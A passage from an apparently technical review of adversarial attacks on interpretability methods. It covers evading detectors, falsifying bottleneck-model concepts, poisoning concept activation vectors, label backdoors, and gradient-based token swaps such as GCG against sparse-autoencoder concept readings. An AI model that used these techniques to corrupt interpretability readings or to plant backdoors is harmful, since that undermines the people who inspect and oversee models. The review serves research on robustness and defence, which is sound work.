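Yun and colleagues then ran PGD with the detector's score in the loss and a budget of 8/255 per pixel value. They measured robust accuracy as the share of images on which the attack either failed to change the answer or set off the detector. It was only 21–23% with the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, and 44–54% with the threshold set to flag 25%.

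The attack succeeded even though its two goals conflicted. On 99.8% of the images checked, the gradient for changing the answer pointed partly against the gradient for lowering the reconstruction part of the score, with a median cosine of −0.76. This conflict makes each step less efficient, but an image may still meet both goals.

Pairing the detector with a classifier trained on attacked images brought robust accuracy to about 93%. Raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% added at most 1.3 percentage points, which suggests that most of the robust accuracy came from the classifier.

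*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tests a detector that does use named concepts, though only at CLIP's output. The detector compares an image's embedding with those of 70 general text prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other broad categories. A small network then classifies the image as clean or attacked from 43 summary numbers, including how stable the similarities are when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. The table gives the detector's AUC in percent for one size of CLIP encoder. STL-10 is another collection of photographs in ten classes. The warping attack bends the image slightly instead of changing its colours.

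| Images and attack | Attack ignores the detector | Attack targets the detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 98.9 | 82.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 99.6 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 99.9 | 76.9 |
| STL-10, PGD | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| STL-10, Carlini–Wagner | 98.2 | 81.4 |
| STL-10, warping | 99.5 | 84.1 |

The two columns come from separate experiments, so the differences are approximate. The detector still partly works under a targeted attack, but with an AUC of about 80%, it rates a random attacked image as less suspicious than a random clean one about one time in five. The concepts also provide only part of the signal. In a test with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, summaries of the concept categories alone caught 74% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding the stability measures raised this to 88%, and the full detector caught 93%.

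One consistency check has held up better. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of different models on the same image, and its attacker adds a term that rewards agreement between them. Detection got worse as this term gained weight, but the AUC was still 0.95 at a weight of 0.995. Outputs for different tasks may be harder to change together than readings from two layers of one network. Alternatively, an attack with so much weight on agreement may often fail to do its intended damage. The AUC alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

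## Can an attacker change the concepts a bottleneck model reports and leave its answer alone?

Yes. Sinha and colleagues designed an attack to erase concepts while keeping the model's answer the same. In standard concept bottleneck models, it erased between 44% and 67% of the concepts they targeted. Training on attacked images lowered these rates considerably but made the models less accurate. Later researchers have asked whether a bottleneck makes the answer itself harder to attack, and whether a model can still answer correctly when its concepts are wrong.

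### How wrong concepts can give the same answer

A bottleneck model computes its answer from the concepts alone, so wrong concepts might seem bound to produce a wrong answer. But many different sets of concept values lead to the same answer. Take an invented model that grades a knee X-ray with the formula

grade = 1 + 0.5 × bone spurs + 0.5 × joint space narrowing

A knee with no spurs (0) and clear narrowing (2) gets grade 2. If an attacker raises the spur value to 2 and lowers the narrowing value to 0, the grade is still 2, but the doctor reads about bone spurs that aren't there. With ten concepts and a linear formula, nine independent directions of change leave the grade the same. The attacker has even more options with a model that chooses between classes, because the class scores can change as long as the same class still has the highest score.

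Sinha and colleagues define three versions of this attack. Erasure removes a concept the model had found, such as a real bone spur. Introduction adds one it had not found. Confounding does both at once, as in the example above, where spurs replace narrowing.

The attacker wants to maximise the number of concepts that cross the threshold between "absent" and "present", which is 0.5 for yes-or-no concepts. A count has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a weighted sum of the concept scores and the score of the original class. It takes small gradient steps, as PGD does, and stops if the predicted class changes or if the change to a pixel reaches the budget. The X-ray grade is a continuous number, so the attack penalises any change in it, though the grade may still drift a little.

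### How often the attack worked

Sinha and colleagues tested 500 random images from each of three datasets. ConceptMNIST contains handwritten digits labelled with 12 concepts, ten for which digit it is and two for whether its printed form has curved or straight lines. CUB contains bird photographs and OAI contains knee X-rays, and Koh and colleagues used both for the original bottleneck models. Sinha's team skipped images that the model already misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly.

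Besides joint and sequential training, they tried a hybrid that trains the concept part alone for the first half and both parts together for the second half. The table gives the percentage of targeted concepts that each attack erased. An X-ray concept counted as erased if its value moved by more than 2. The "defended" models were trained adversarially, as described below.

| Model and attack | ConceptMNIST | Birds | Knee X-rays |
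|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Sequential | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Hybrid | 51 | 59 | 54 |
| Joint, defended | 22 | 32 | 5 |
| Hybrid, defended | 18 | 23 | 1 |
| Joint, attack that ignores concepts | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The last row comes from an ordinary attack that targets only the class score. It erased almost no concepts, so an attacker who wants to erase a particular concept has to target it. But in the introduction test, where the ordinary attack could run for 5,000 steps instead of 1,000, it added 53% as many concepts as the digit images originally had.

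The introduction attack added 114% more concepts for the jointly trained model on the digits and 33% more on the birds. In both cases, the model kept over 90% of its original concepts. The attack doesn't apply to the X-rays because every clinical variable has a value.

For confounding, Sinha and colleagues divided the number of concepts reported both before and after the attack by the number reported at either point. On the birds, this score fell to 0.20 for joint training, which is what two sets of 30 concepts would score if they shared only ten.

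It is harder to judge whether a person would have noticed the changes. The budget for the birds was 0.2 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 51/255, more than six times the 8/255 common in the image attacks described earlier. The budgets for the digits and X-rays were 30 and 10, in units that Sinha and colleagues don't explain. A thousand steps of the published size, 0.0001, can move a pixel value by at most 0.1, so raising the budget from 0.2 to 0.4 should have made no difference. But it increased erasure on the birds from 65% to 99%, so at least one of the published settings must be wrong or incomplete.

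### Why joint training is weaker

Joint training lets a concept come to reflect whatever helps predict the answer, and Sinha and colleagues argue that this ties the concepts to spurious patterns. If the "bone spur" score depends on some faint feature of the X-ray, the attacker can change the score by altering that feature, without changing anything that looks like a spur.

They didn't test this explanation directly. Another possibility is that joint training produces worse concept predictions, which are easier to push across the threshold. On the birds, the concept error was 13% with joint training and 7% with sequential training. But on ConceptMNIST both had an error of 3%, and the gap in erasure was largest there, so accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

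The ranking also depends on the attack. Sequential training had lower erasure rates, but when Sinha and colleagues used confounding on the X-rays, the average concept value moved by 1.06 in the sequentially trained model and by 0.57 in the jointly trained one.

### Training on attacked images

The defence, which Sinha and colleagues call robust concept learning, adds an attack to each round of training:

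1. Take a training image and change its pixels in small steps, within a budget, to make the concept predictions as wrong as possible.
2. Update the model to predict the right class and concepts on the original image, and also the right concepts on the altered one.

They combined this with joint and hybrid training. The hybrid version gave the lowest erasure rates on all three datasets. On the X-rays, it also reduced the average change under confounding from 0.7 to 0.0019.

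Introduction on the birds seems to be an exception. The main results give 23% for the defended hybrid model and 13% for the defended joint model. But a second set of results gives the hybrid model 7% at the same budget and 12% at twice the budget. An attack shouldn't become weaker when its budget doubles, so the 23% may be an error. The 7% is also doubtful, because the same pair of figures, 7% and 61% retention, appears in the results for confounding.

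The defended models made more errors on the birds than the standard models, although Sinha and colleagues describe the two sets of errors as similar. Classification error rose from 19% to 27% with joint training and from 21% to 28% with hybrid training, and concept error rose from 13% to 19% and from 11% to 18%, respectively. The defended models graded the X-rays somewhat less accurately but predicted their concepts slightly better.

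Sinha and colleagues also raised the attack's budget against the defended hybrid models. Erasure on the birds increased from 23% to 36% as the budget grew from 0.2 to 0.5, while erasure on the X-rays stayed at 1% when the budget doubled. The attack used the defended model's weights to compute gradients, but they describe no attack designed around the defence. Their search also always starts from the original image, so the constant 1% could mean either that the model is robust or that the search got stuck.

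### Measuring the distance to a wrong answer

Another line of work uses the concepts as a route to changing the answer. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, asks how far the concept values must move before a bottleneck model names a different class. If the answer part is linear, the distance to the boundary with another class t is

(score of the predicted class − score of t) / ‖w(predicted) − w(t)‖

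where each w holds a class's weights on the concepts. This is the distance formula for a linear probe, applied to the concept values instead of the activation. Sridhar takes the distance to the nearest boundary and defines an image's "attackability" as its reciprocal. An image at distance 0.5 has an attackability of 2.

Because the score averages reciprocals, a few images with small distances can dominate it. If nine images lie at distance 10 and one at 0.01, the average attackability is about 10, and almost all of that comes from the closest image. The score also ignores how hard it is to produce the required concept values by changing the image. An attacker who could edit the concept layer directly would have no reason to keep the change small, so the distance matters only for attackers who have to change the image.

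Sridhar argues that a greater distance between concept values requires a greater pixel change. If a pixel change of length 1 can't move the concept values by more than L, then a concept change of length D needs a pixel change of at least D/L. This is correct, but it protects the model only if L is small. The proposed defence, SPECTRA, trains the answer part to increase the distance but doesn't limit L.

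The experiments used 15 of the 200 bird species and 312 concepts. Sridhar varied the weight of the SPECTRA penalty, and four of the settings show the pattern:

| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Attackability | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 2.196 | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 0.070 | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 0.000 | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 0.000 | 36,764,692 |

The abstract reports a rise in distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 alongside an accuracy loss of at most 2.2%, but these results come from different settings. The setting that produced a distance of over 4,200 lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy. The setting Sridhar recommends, 0.083, lost 2 points and had a distance of 14.30.

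Even 14.30 is too large to fit the definition. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. Two images that the model assigns to different species must be at least as far apart as the sum of their distances to the nearest boundary. If both distances were 14.30, the images would have to be at least 28.6 apart, which is impossible.

One of the two formulas Sridhar gives for computing the attack may be the cause. It finds a point where the target class leads every other class by the same tiny amount. That point may be much further away than the nearest boundary and outside the allowed range of concept values. SPECTRA could then increase the reported distance while hardly moving the nearest boundary. Sridhar also shows two altered bird photographs that fooled the undefended model but not the SPECTRA model. Two pictures are too few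 to establish that the defence works against attacks on pixels.

Sridhar calls this the first systematic study of concept-level attacks on bottleneck models. Sinha and colleagues had already called their own work the "first systematic study", and Sridhar doesn't cite it. One attack preserves the model's answer and the other changes it, but both manipulate a bottleneck's concepts through the image. Sinha and colleagues measured this on far more images.

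### Does a bottleneck make the answer harder to attack?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether bottlenecks make models more robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Sinha and colleagues' results with a 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues, which found that bottleneck models, especially sequentially trained ones, kept more correct answers than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks.

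The two results are compatible. Rasheed and colleagues tried to change the answer and compared bottleneck models with ordinary ones. Sinha and colleagues tried to change the concepts while preserving the answer, and they compared only bottleneck models. A model's concepts can be easy to change even when its answer is hard to change. A stable answer helps an attacker who wants the model to report false concepts without changing its answer.

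Zhang and colleagues also distinguish attacks by where the attacker makes changes. They used an image generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Partway through, the generator explicitly represents 15 bird attributes. An attacker can alter either the latent code, which changes the picture in unnamed ways, or the attributes. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifier and a bottleneck model built on the same network then classify the resulting picture.

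They attacked both classifiers with a variant of PGD, starting from pictures that both classified the same way. The table gives robust accuracy, treating that original shared answer as correct.

| What the attacker changes | Budget | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's attributes | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
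| Generator's attributes | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck model did better when the attacker changed the latent code and worse when the attacker changed the attributes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bottleneck filters out variation unrelated to its concepts, but lets an attacker who changes the concepts affect the answer more directly.

Their other tests support only part of this. When they added random noise to the latent code instead of searching for an attack, the bottleneck model changed its answer slightly more often than the ordinary one (31.4% against 27.1% at the smallest noise level). The differences under latent noise were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They also computed certificates, which guarantee that no change to the latent code below a certain size can alter a majority vote over many noisy copies. At a middle noise level, that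 size was 0.092 for the bottleneck model and 0.103 for the ordinary one. The bottleneck model's advantage appears only under the PGD variant. It could be a real advantage against deliberate attacks, or the search may have worked less well on the bottleneck model.

The attributes belong to the generator, so changing "red wing" can give the bird in the picture a different wing, and a new answer may then be right. When Zhang and colleagues flipped five of the 15 attributes at random, both classifiers changed their answer about 80% of the time. Some of the new answers may have been reasonable responses to a different-looking bird, whereas the other attacks in this section are meant to leave the content unchanged.

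Whether a bottleneck makes a classifier's answers more or less robust also depends on the task and the network. On RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten easily distinguished classes of everyday objects, latent noise almost never changed either model's answer. After Zhang and colleagues added similar-looking classes, the bottleneck version of ResNet-50 was generally at least as stable under latent noise as the ordinary one. With DenseNet-161, another image network, the bottleneck version was less stable. In a 20-class version of the dataset, moderate noise changed its answer 9.95% of the time, compared with 6.68% for the ordinary network.

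### Right answers from wrong concepts

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, accept that an attacker can change the concepts and try to keep the answer correct anyway. A neural probabilistic circuit is a bottleneck model with two parts. A neural network estimates attributes such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit stores how likely each class is for each combination of attributes. The model then computes

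P(class | image) = sum over all combinations of P(combination | image) × P(class | combination)

An attack that turns "red" into "blue" shifts weight to a different combination of attributes, possibly one that never occurs in the data. Chen and Zhao's robust version treats such a combination as a corrupted copy of the nearest real one, as an error-correcting code does with a garbled message. If the real combinations of any two classes differ in at least d attributes, the model can tolerate up to (d − 1)/2 wrong attributes, rounded down.

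For example, suppose there are only two traffic signs, (red, circle, slash) for "no entry" and (blue, square, arrow) for "one way". They differ in three attributes, so r is 1. An attack on a no-entry sign lowers the probability of red from 1 to 0.1 and raises that of blue to 0.9. The original circuit now puts 90% of its weight on (blue, circle, slash), a sign that doesn't exist, so its class estimate for that combination may be meaningless. The robust version counts the combination towards "no entry", because only one attribute is wrong.

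Chen and Zhao tested this on images made of several handwritten digits, where each digit is an attribute and the answer is their sum. They used PGD to corrupt one digit's reading at a time. With five digits and changes of up to 0.11 per pixel value, the original circuit gave the right sum less than 40% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the robust version. Both had about 99% accuracy on clean images. The robust version's advantage shrank once the attacker targeted more than r digits.

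The method needs classes that differ in several attributes. Chen and Zhao restricted their datasets to combinations that differed in at least three to five attributes. Some signs in the full traffic sign dataset, from which they drew one test, differ in only one attribute, so r is 0 and the model can't correct any errors. Even on the restricted set of signs, the robust version did no better than the original. An attack on one attribute often corrupted others, probably because the network had learned to associate attributes that occur together, such as white and diamond-shaped. Training on attacked images reduced this spread and made both versions more robust.

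Chen and Zhao also prove an upper limit on how much an attack can change each version's class probabilities, under an assumption about the attribute network. The limit is much lower for the robust version. A lower limit doesn't prove that the actual change is smaller, because the original version may stay far below its own limit. A model whose probabilities change little may still not be useful. When Chen and Zhao set r to 5 in the five-digit task, the answer no longer depended on the image, so the attack had no effect and accuracy was 29.9%.

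Their attacks aimed to corrupt the attributes, not the final answer. An attacker who knew about the correction could instead push just enough attributes towards another class's combination to change the answer. The correction also leaves the attributes unprotected. In the traffic sign example, the model correctly answers "no entry" but still reports that the sign is blue. Sinha and colleagues' attacker wants this outcome, and the correction makes it easier to achieve because it keeps the answer the same without any effort from the attacker. A robust answer may be enough for a car that only needs to recognise the sign, but a doctor who reads the concepts needs those to be correct too.

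### Concepts from CLIP and language models

The models above mostly rely on concepts labelled in advance, which are expensive to collect. Developers can instead ask a language model to propose the concepts. Zhang and colleagues partly did this by adding concepts from a language model to the 18 that came with RIVAL-10. They then flipped ten attributes in the generator at random. With 27 concepts in total, the ordinary classifier changed its answer 9.42% of the time and the bottleneck model 9.29%, a difference well within the variation between samples. With 36 concepts the figures were 2.65% and 3.11%, so adding concepts did not consistently favour the bottleneck model. Ten flips are a smaller share of a longer list, which may partly explain why both models changed their answers less often with 36 concepts.

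Chen and Zhao suggest using multimodal models such as CLIP to supply concepts for datasets that have no labels. A CLIP bottleneck that scored each concept by comparing the image's embedding with that of a phrase like "red wing" would probably share CLIP's weakness to PGD. Croce and colleagues successfully attacked CLIP's similarity judgements, but they didn't have to keep a final answer the same, so their result doesn't show how easily an attacker could falsify the bottleneck's concepts without changing the class.

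## Can a probe be corrupted through the examples that define it?

An attacker can corrupt a CAV by altering the few dozen example images that define it, which changes every later interpretation that uses the vector. Brown and Kvinge demonstrated this with small pixel changes to photographs of stripes. In the TCAV results, stripes then appeared much less important to a network's "zebra" class, although neither the network nor the zebra photographs had changed.

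The attacks in the previous sections affect one image at a time. Concept examples are a more valuable target because analysts tend to collect them once and reuse them many times. There are also few examples per concept. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) gives an average of 50 for Broden, a widely used collection.

### How the examples determine the vector

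The difference-of-means method shows the dependence most directly. Give each concept example the label y = 1 and each non-concept example the label y = −1, then approximate every activation as its label times a single vector w. The w with the smallest total squared error is the average of the labelled activations:

w = (y₁h(x₁) + y₂h(x₂) + … + yₙh(xₙ)) / n

With equal numbers of both kinds of example, this is half the difference between the two group means. The length of w doesn't affect the sign of any sensitivity, so the half can go:

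w = m(concept) − m(non-concept)

In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed that FastCAV, another recent method, gives a vector in exactly the same direction. Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, gives nearly the same direction when the penalty is strong. The rest of this section therefore applies to more than one way of fitting a CAV.

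Suppose an attacker moves every concept activation a fraction t of the way towards some point u. The concept mean moves by the same fraction, and the new vector is

w′ = (1 − t)(m(concept) − m(non-concept)) + t(u − m(non-concept))

If u is the mean activation of a different concept, the last bracket is that concept's own CAV, and w′ is a mixture of the two CAVs. For example, suppose the "corgi" vector is (2, 0), the "honeycombed" vector is (0, 2) and t is 0.75. The new "corgi" vector is then (0.5, 1.5), which points mostly towards "honeycombed".

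If u is instead the centre of random, unrelated images, it lies close to the non-concept mean, so the last bracket is nearly zero and the formula only shortens the vector. But the analyst estimates the non-concept mean from a small sample, and the error in that estimate doesn't shrink, so it has a larger effect on the fitted vector's direction. Suppose the true difference is (2, 0) and the sampling error is (0, 0.2). The fitted vector is (2, 0.2), about 6 degrees off. With t = 0.95, the difference shrinks to (0.1, 0) and the fitted vector becomes (0.1, 0.2), about 63 degrees off.

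### Moving the concept images

Brown and Kvinge first posted their attack in October 2021, and a workshop version followed in 2023. Their attacker can read and overwrite the concept images, either before or after the analyst collects them, and has a copy of the network or a substitute for it. To attack "striped", the attacker does the following:

1. Choose a destination. To make stripes seem unimportant, this is a set of 1,000 random photographs. To make stripes pass for another concept, it is a set of examples of that concept.
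2. Compute the network's activations for the destination images at one layer and average them.
3. Use PGD (20 steps, with a budget of 8/255) to alter each striped image so that its activation comes as close as possible to that average.

Brown and Kvinge point out that the attacker doesn't need to know which interpretability method the analyst will use, as long as that method fits a linear boundary to the examples.

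Most of the experiments used InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each concept, Brown and Kvinge took 40 images, many from a collection of texture photographs. They fitted the CAV 70 times, each time against a different set of 50 random photographs. They scored each concept by averaging the sensitivities of a class's images, so the size of each sensitivity counted as well as its sign.

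The attack on "scaly" lowered that concept's score for all the snake classes. An analyst who didn't know about the attack would conclude that the network hardly uses scales to recognise snakes. The effect was uneven. For green snakes, the score barely fell at layer mixed3b but fell a lot at the next layer tested.

The attack can also make an irrelevant concept look important. Brown and Kvinge moved images of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures towards the centre of the "honeycombed" examples. All three concepts then scored higher for the honeycomb class at every layer tested, which wrongly suggests that the network partly relies on them to recognise honeycombs.

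Brown and Kvinge's 2023 supplement gives the TCAV scores of "striped" for the zebra class. The last column shows the scores when the attack targeted the same layer that TCAV then analysed.

| Layer | Clean images | Images with random noise | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| mixed3b | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| mixed4a | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| mixed4b | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

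At three of the four layers, noise had little effect and the attack had a large one. At mixed3b, noise alone caused more than half of the drop. (The altered images also worked at other layers and partly on other architectures, which a later section covers.)

Analysts sometimes fit a CAV against a rival concept instead of random photographs, to see which of the two matters more. The attack reversed these comparisons too. Before the attack, "striped" was more important for zebras than "dotted" or "zigzagged". Afterwards, "dotted" was much more important than "striped" at all three layers tested, and "zigzagged" was also more important, though only slightly at two of them.

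*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) repeated the attack on the same type of network. Moving "dotted" images towards "striped" raised the ordinary TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96 at the attacked layer. The score from a CAV that combines information from many layers rose only from 0.38 to 0.49 at that layer. But averaged over all layers, the combined vector's score rose from 0.37 to 0.53, compared with 0.46 to 0.75 for the standard method. This was a single case study, and the attack targeted only one layer, whereas an attacker who knew about the combined vector could target several.

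### How much of the damage is just noise?

Brown and Kvinge also attacked faceted feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron and uses a CAV to steer the image towards a concept. They used a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance to measure how far apart sets of these images were in another network's features.

Two clean runs with different examples were 0.26 apart. Images generated after the attack were 1.39 and 1.34 away from those two runs. In the published examples, the "striped" and "dotted" pictures no longer resembled their concepts.

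But ordinary Gaussian noise on the concept images gave distances of 1.21 and 1.14. The noisy and attacked results were only 0.36 apart, not much farther than two clean runs. Most of the change in the visualisations therefore didn't require optimisation, so these distances are much weaker evidence for the attack than the zebra scores. Brown and Kvinge concluded that concept-based methods are brittle even without an attacker, and warned that natural differences between the concept images and the network's training images might also distort the results.

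### Changing what counts as "not striped"

So far the attacker has moved only one of the two means in the formula for w, the mean of the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues point out that a CAV can depend just as strongly on the non-concept examples, which analysts choose rather arbitrarily.

A toy network shows how far this can go. Its activations have two entries, the first of which rises with stripes and the second with brightness. The striped examples have a mean of (2, 0) and the random photographs a mean of (0, 0), so w = (2, 0). The gradient of the "zebra" score is (1, −0.5), which means that stripes raise the score and brightness lowers it. The sensitivity is

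2 × 1 + 0 × (−0.5) = 2

Now replace the random photographs with a set whose mean is (2, −2). The striped examples stay the same, but the vector becomes w = (0, 2), and the sensitivity is

0 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1

Both groups now have the same average in the first entry, so stripes no longer separate them. The vector is still labeled "striped" but measures brightness. If every zebra photograph had this gradient, the TCAV score would fall from 1 to 0.

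An analyst would probably notice if the "random" photographs were all dark and striped, so a practical attack would need ordinary-looking photographs that produce the same activations. PGD might be able to make them, but Brown and Kvinge altered only the concept images and listed attacks on the non-concept images as future work.

Schnoor and colleagues' own attack doesn't alter images at all. It acts in latent space, the space of activations, where it manipulates the CAV directly so that as many sensitivities as possible get the sign the attacker wants. They demonstrated it at one layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where two choices of target signs for three classes produced clearly different distributions of sensitivities. (The objective they print uses the classes' activations where the sensitivity would use gradients, so it isn't entirely clear what they optimised.)

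The paper presents this as a worst case, in which the attacker can choose the vector freely. If the gradients of the images are linearly independent, some vector gives each image whichever sign the attacker wants. It remains unclear whether any plausible set of photographs would lead an analyst to fit such a vector.

The choice of examples matters even without an attack. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) examines how the dataset affects four representative methods. According to Wenkmann and Garreau's summary of the result, CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets.

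### Would the usual checks catch it?

The two attacks need very different access. Brown and Kvinge's attacker needs to overwrite 40 images and have a reasonable copy of the network. Schnoor and colleagues' attacker needs control of the activations or the vector itself, and anyone with that much access to the analyst's system could also edit the final report. The concept images are easier to reach, especially if the analyst downloads them from the open web.

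Tracking where the examples came from is therefore the most direct protection. An analyst can store a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if any pixel changes, then recompute it before each use and check that the two match. This catches tampering after the images enter the collection, but not before.

Kim and colleagues' advice to refit the CAV against fresh random images addresses a different problem, the variation caused by the choice of random images. Wenkmann and Garreau note that this choice alone might give a concept a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved under mild assumptions, and confirmed in experiments, that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using four times as many roughly halves the typical error. The TCAV score may still be unstable, because an image's sensitivity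 can switch sign after a tiny change in the vector if it is almost exactly zero. *α-TCAV* (2026) also warns that a stable vector doesn't guarantee a stable score. Averaging over several runs also reduces the score's variation.

Repeating the test with different random images doesn't remove an error that is the same in every run. Brown and Kvinge's results come from 70 sets of random images, but the altered concept images were present each time. Repetition works better against an attacker who can corrupt only some of the random images. If one corrupted set out of 70 lowers that run's score from 0.9 to 0.1, the average falls only to about 0.89.

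The significance test has the same limitation, because it only shows whether the random choice of images could explain the result. If altered corgi images give a high score in nearly every run, "corgi" passes the test easily.

Visualising the vector doesn't seem to reveal the attack either. Kim and colleagues had suggested using DeepDream, which generates a picture to match a given direction in activation space, to confirm that a CAV represents its concept. Brown and Kvinge tried it on attacked vectors for "striped", "honeycombed" and "scaly". Apart from unnatural colours, the pictures still resembled those from the clean vectors.

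A better check might be to test the fitted probe on striped photographs from an independent source, since the attacker may have altered all the photographs in the original folder in the same way. A vector that no longer points towards stripes should classify the independent photographs poorly. The analyst could also fit a second CAV to the independent photographs and compare the two vectors. Vectors fitted to clean datasets can also differ, so a mismatch would justify inspecting the images but wouldn't prove an attack.

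### Backdoors in bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model needs concept labels for its whole training set, and an attacker can also tamper with these. In *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the labels to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present, in this case a particular combination of concept values. The attacker picks some training records, sets 20 of the 116 bird attributes in each to fixed values, and changes the species label to the target species, but leaves the photographs unchanged.

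The basic version uses concepts that matter little for the target species, so the changes attract less attention. A stronger version picks the concepts and values most closely associated with the target. With 2% of the training records altered, the stronger version caused 78% of the test birds to be classified as the target species when the trigger was present, while accuracy on clean birds fell only from 80.7% to 80.3%. Altering 10% raised the success rate to 93% but lowered clean accuracy to 75.5%. On a dataset of animals, the corresponding success rates were only 25% and 65%. Success also varied widely by target species.

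In these tests, Lai and colleagues wrote the trigger directly into the model's predicted concepts. A real attacker would have to supply an image that makes the model predict all 20 values, which they assume is possible. The success rates therefore measure how well the model learned the hidden rule, not how often an attack through an image would work.

Three computer vision experts also tried to find 30 backdoored records among 60 by looking at the concept values. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of backdoored records found with the share of flagged records that were backdoored, were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. The best expert did no better than someone who labelled all 60 records as backdoored.

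In *Guarding the Gate*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence that divides the concepts into groups with similar meanings, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. If the trigger is "olive eyes", it can corrupt only the classifier that uses eye colour, and the others outvote it. The researchers proved that the vote stays the same for triggers up to a certain size. But a trigger of 20 concepts could reach 20 groups, so a guaranteed majority would require at least 41 groups, even if every untouched classifier were right. Dividing 116 concepts among that many groups would leave each classifier fewer than three on average to recognise a bird.

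## How are words chosen to fool a concept reading of text?

An attacker can use the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens would change a concept reading most, then run the model on the most promising ones and keep the one that works best. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used this kind of search in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. Changing a single token in each text nearly doubled the share of SAE concepts it had in common with an unrelated text. Linear probes missed only slightly more cases on the altered texts, but the attack hadn't targeted those probes.

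### What is lost when pixels become tokens

A language model first converts each token to a vector, called its token embedding, by looking it up in a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The rest of the computation is continuous, so backpropagation can compute how a probe's score would respond to a tiny change in an embedding. But an attacker who submits text can't make such a change, because replacing one token with another, such as "profit" with "weather", swaps the whole embedding for a different row of the table.

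Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't take the small steps that PGD uses, and a single token swap can move the embedding far outside the region where the gradient was accurate. The attacker could change the embedding freely and then round it to the nearest token, but the rounding may undo the effect.

Text also has no equivalent of an invisible change, because a reader can see every replaced word. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, point out that changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change a sentiment classifier's answer.

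The attacker's options are finite but usually too many to try one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token text allows about a million single swaps and about 475 billion combinations of two.

### Estimating a swap before trying it

Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced a shortcut. Write e(old) and e(new) for the embeddings of the current token and its replacement, and g for the gradient of the score with respect to the current token's embedding. The estimated change in the score is

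(e(new) − e(old)) · g

This is the approximation used earlier for pixels, with the difference between two embeddings as the change δ. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and scoring each candidate then takes one dot product instead of a full run through the network. To make several swaps, the attacker can recompute the gradient after each one and keep a few of the best partly altered texts.

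*HotFlip* applied the idea to single characters. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used the embedding form above to find short word sequences that each mislead a classifier on many texts. The paper also tried PGD, but the linear estimate converged faster.

The estimate can be badly wrong because a swap is such a long step. Take an invented probe that reads "business" in a headline, with a score that depends on one token's embedding, (p, q):

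score = p + 2q + 4 · max(0, −1 − p)

The last term is a hidden unit that stays off until p falls below −1. The original token has the embedding (1, 1), so the score is 3 and the gradient is (1, 2). The attacker needs a score below zero and considers three replacements:

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Estimated score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | −5 | −2 | 2 |
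| B | (0, −0.5) | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| C | (0, 0.5) | −2 | 1 | 1 |

Word A has the best estimate, but its embedding lies beyond the point where the hidden unit switches on, so the probe still outputs "business". Word B changes the output, and an attacker can find it by running the probe on all three words instead of relying on the estimate.

*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, describes a trade-off between measuring every swap, which is exact but slow, and using the gradient, which is fast but approximate and requires access to the model's weights. A hybrid uses the gradient to shortlist candidates and then measures them. For example, the attack in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) measured the 50 best-ranked tokens at each position. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues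 introduced in 2023 to make language models produce harmful output, repeats a similar cycle many times.

### How good is the shortlist?

Interpretability researchers use the same kind of search to find what activates part of a network. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extended GCG to find readable text that strongly activates a chosen neuron or any other direction in activation space. A linear probe's weight vector w is one such direction. *ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for this task with 205 SAE latents.

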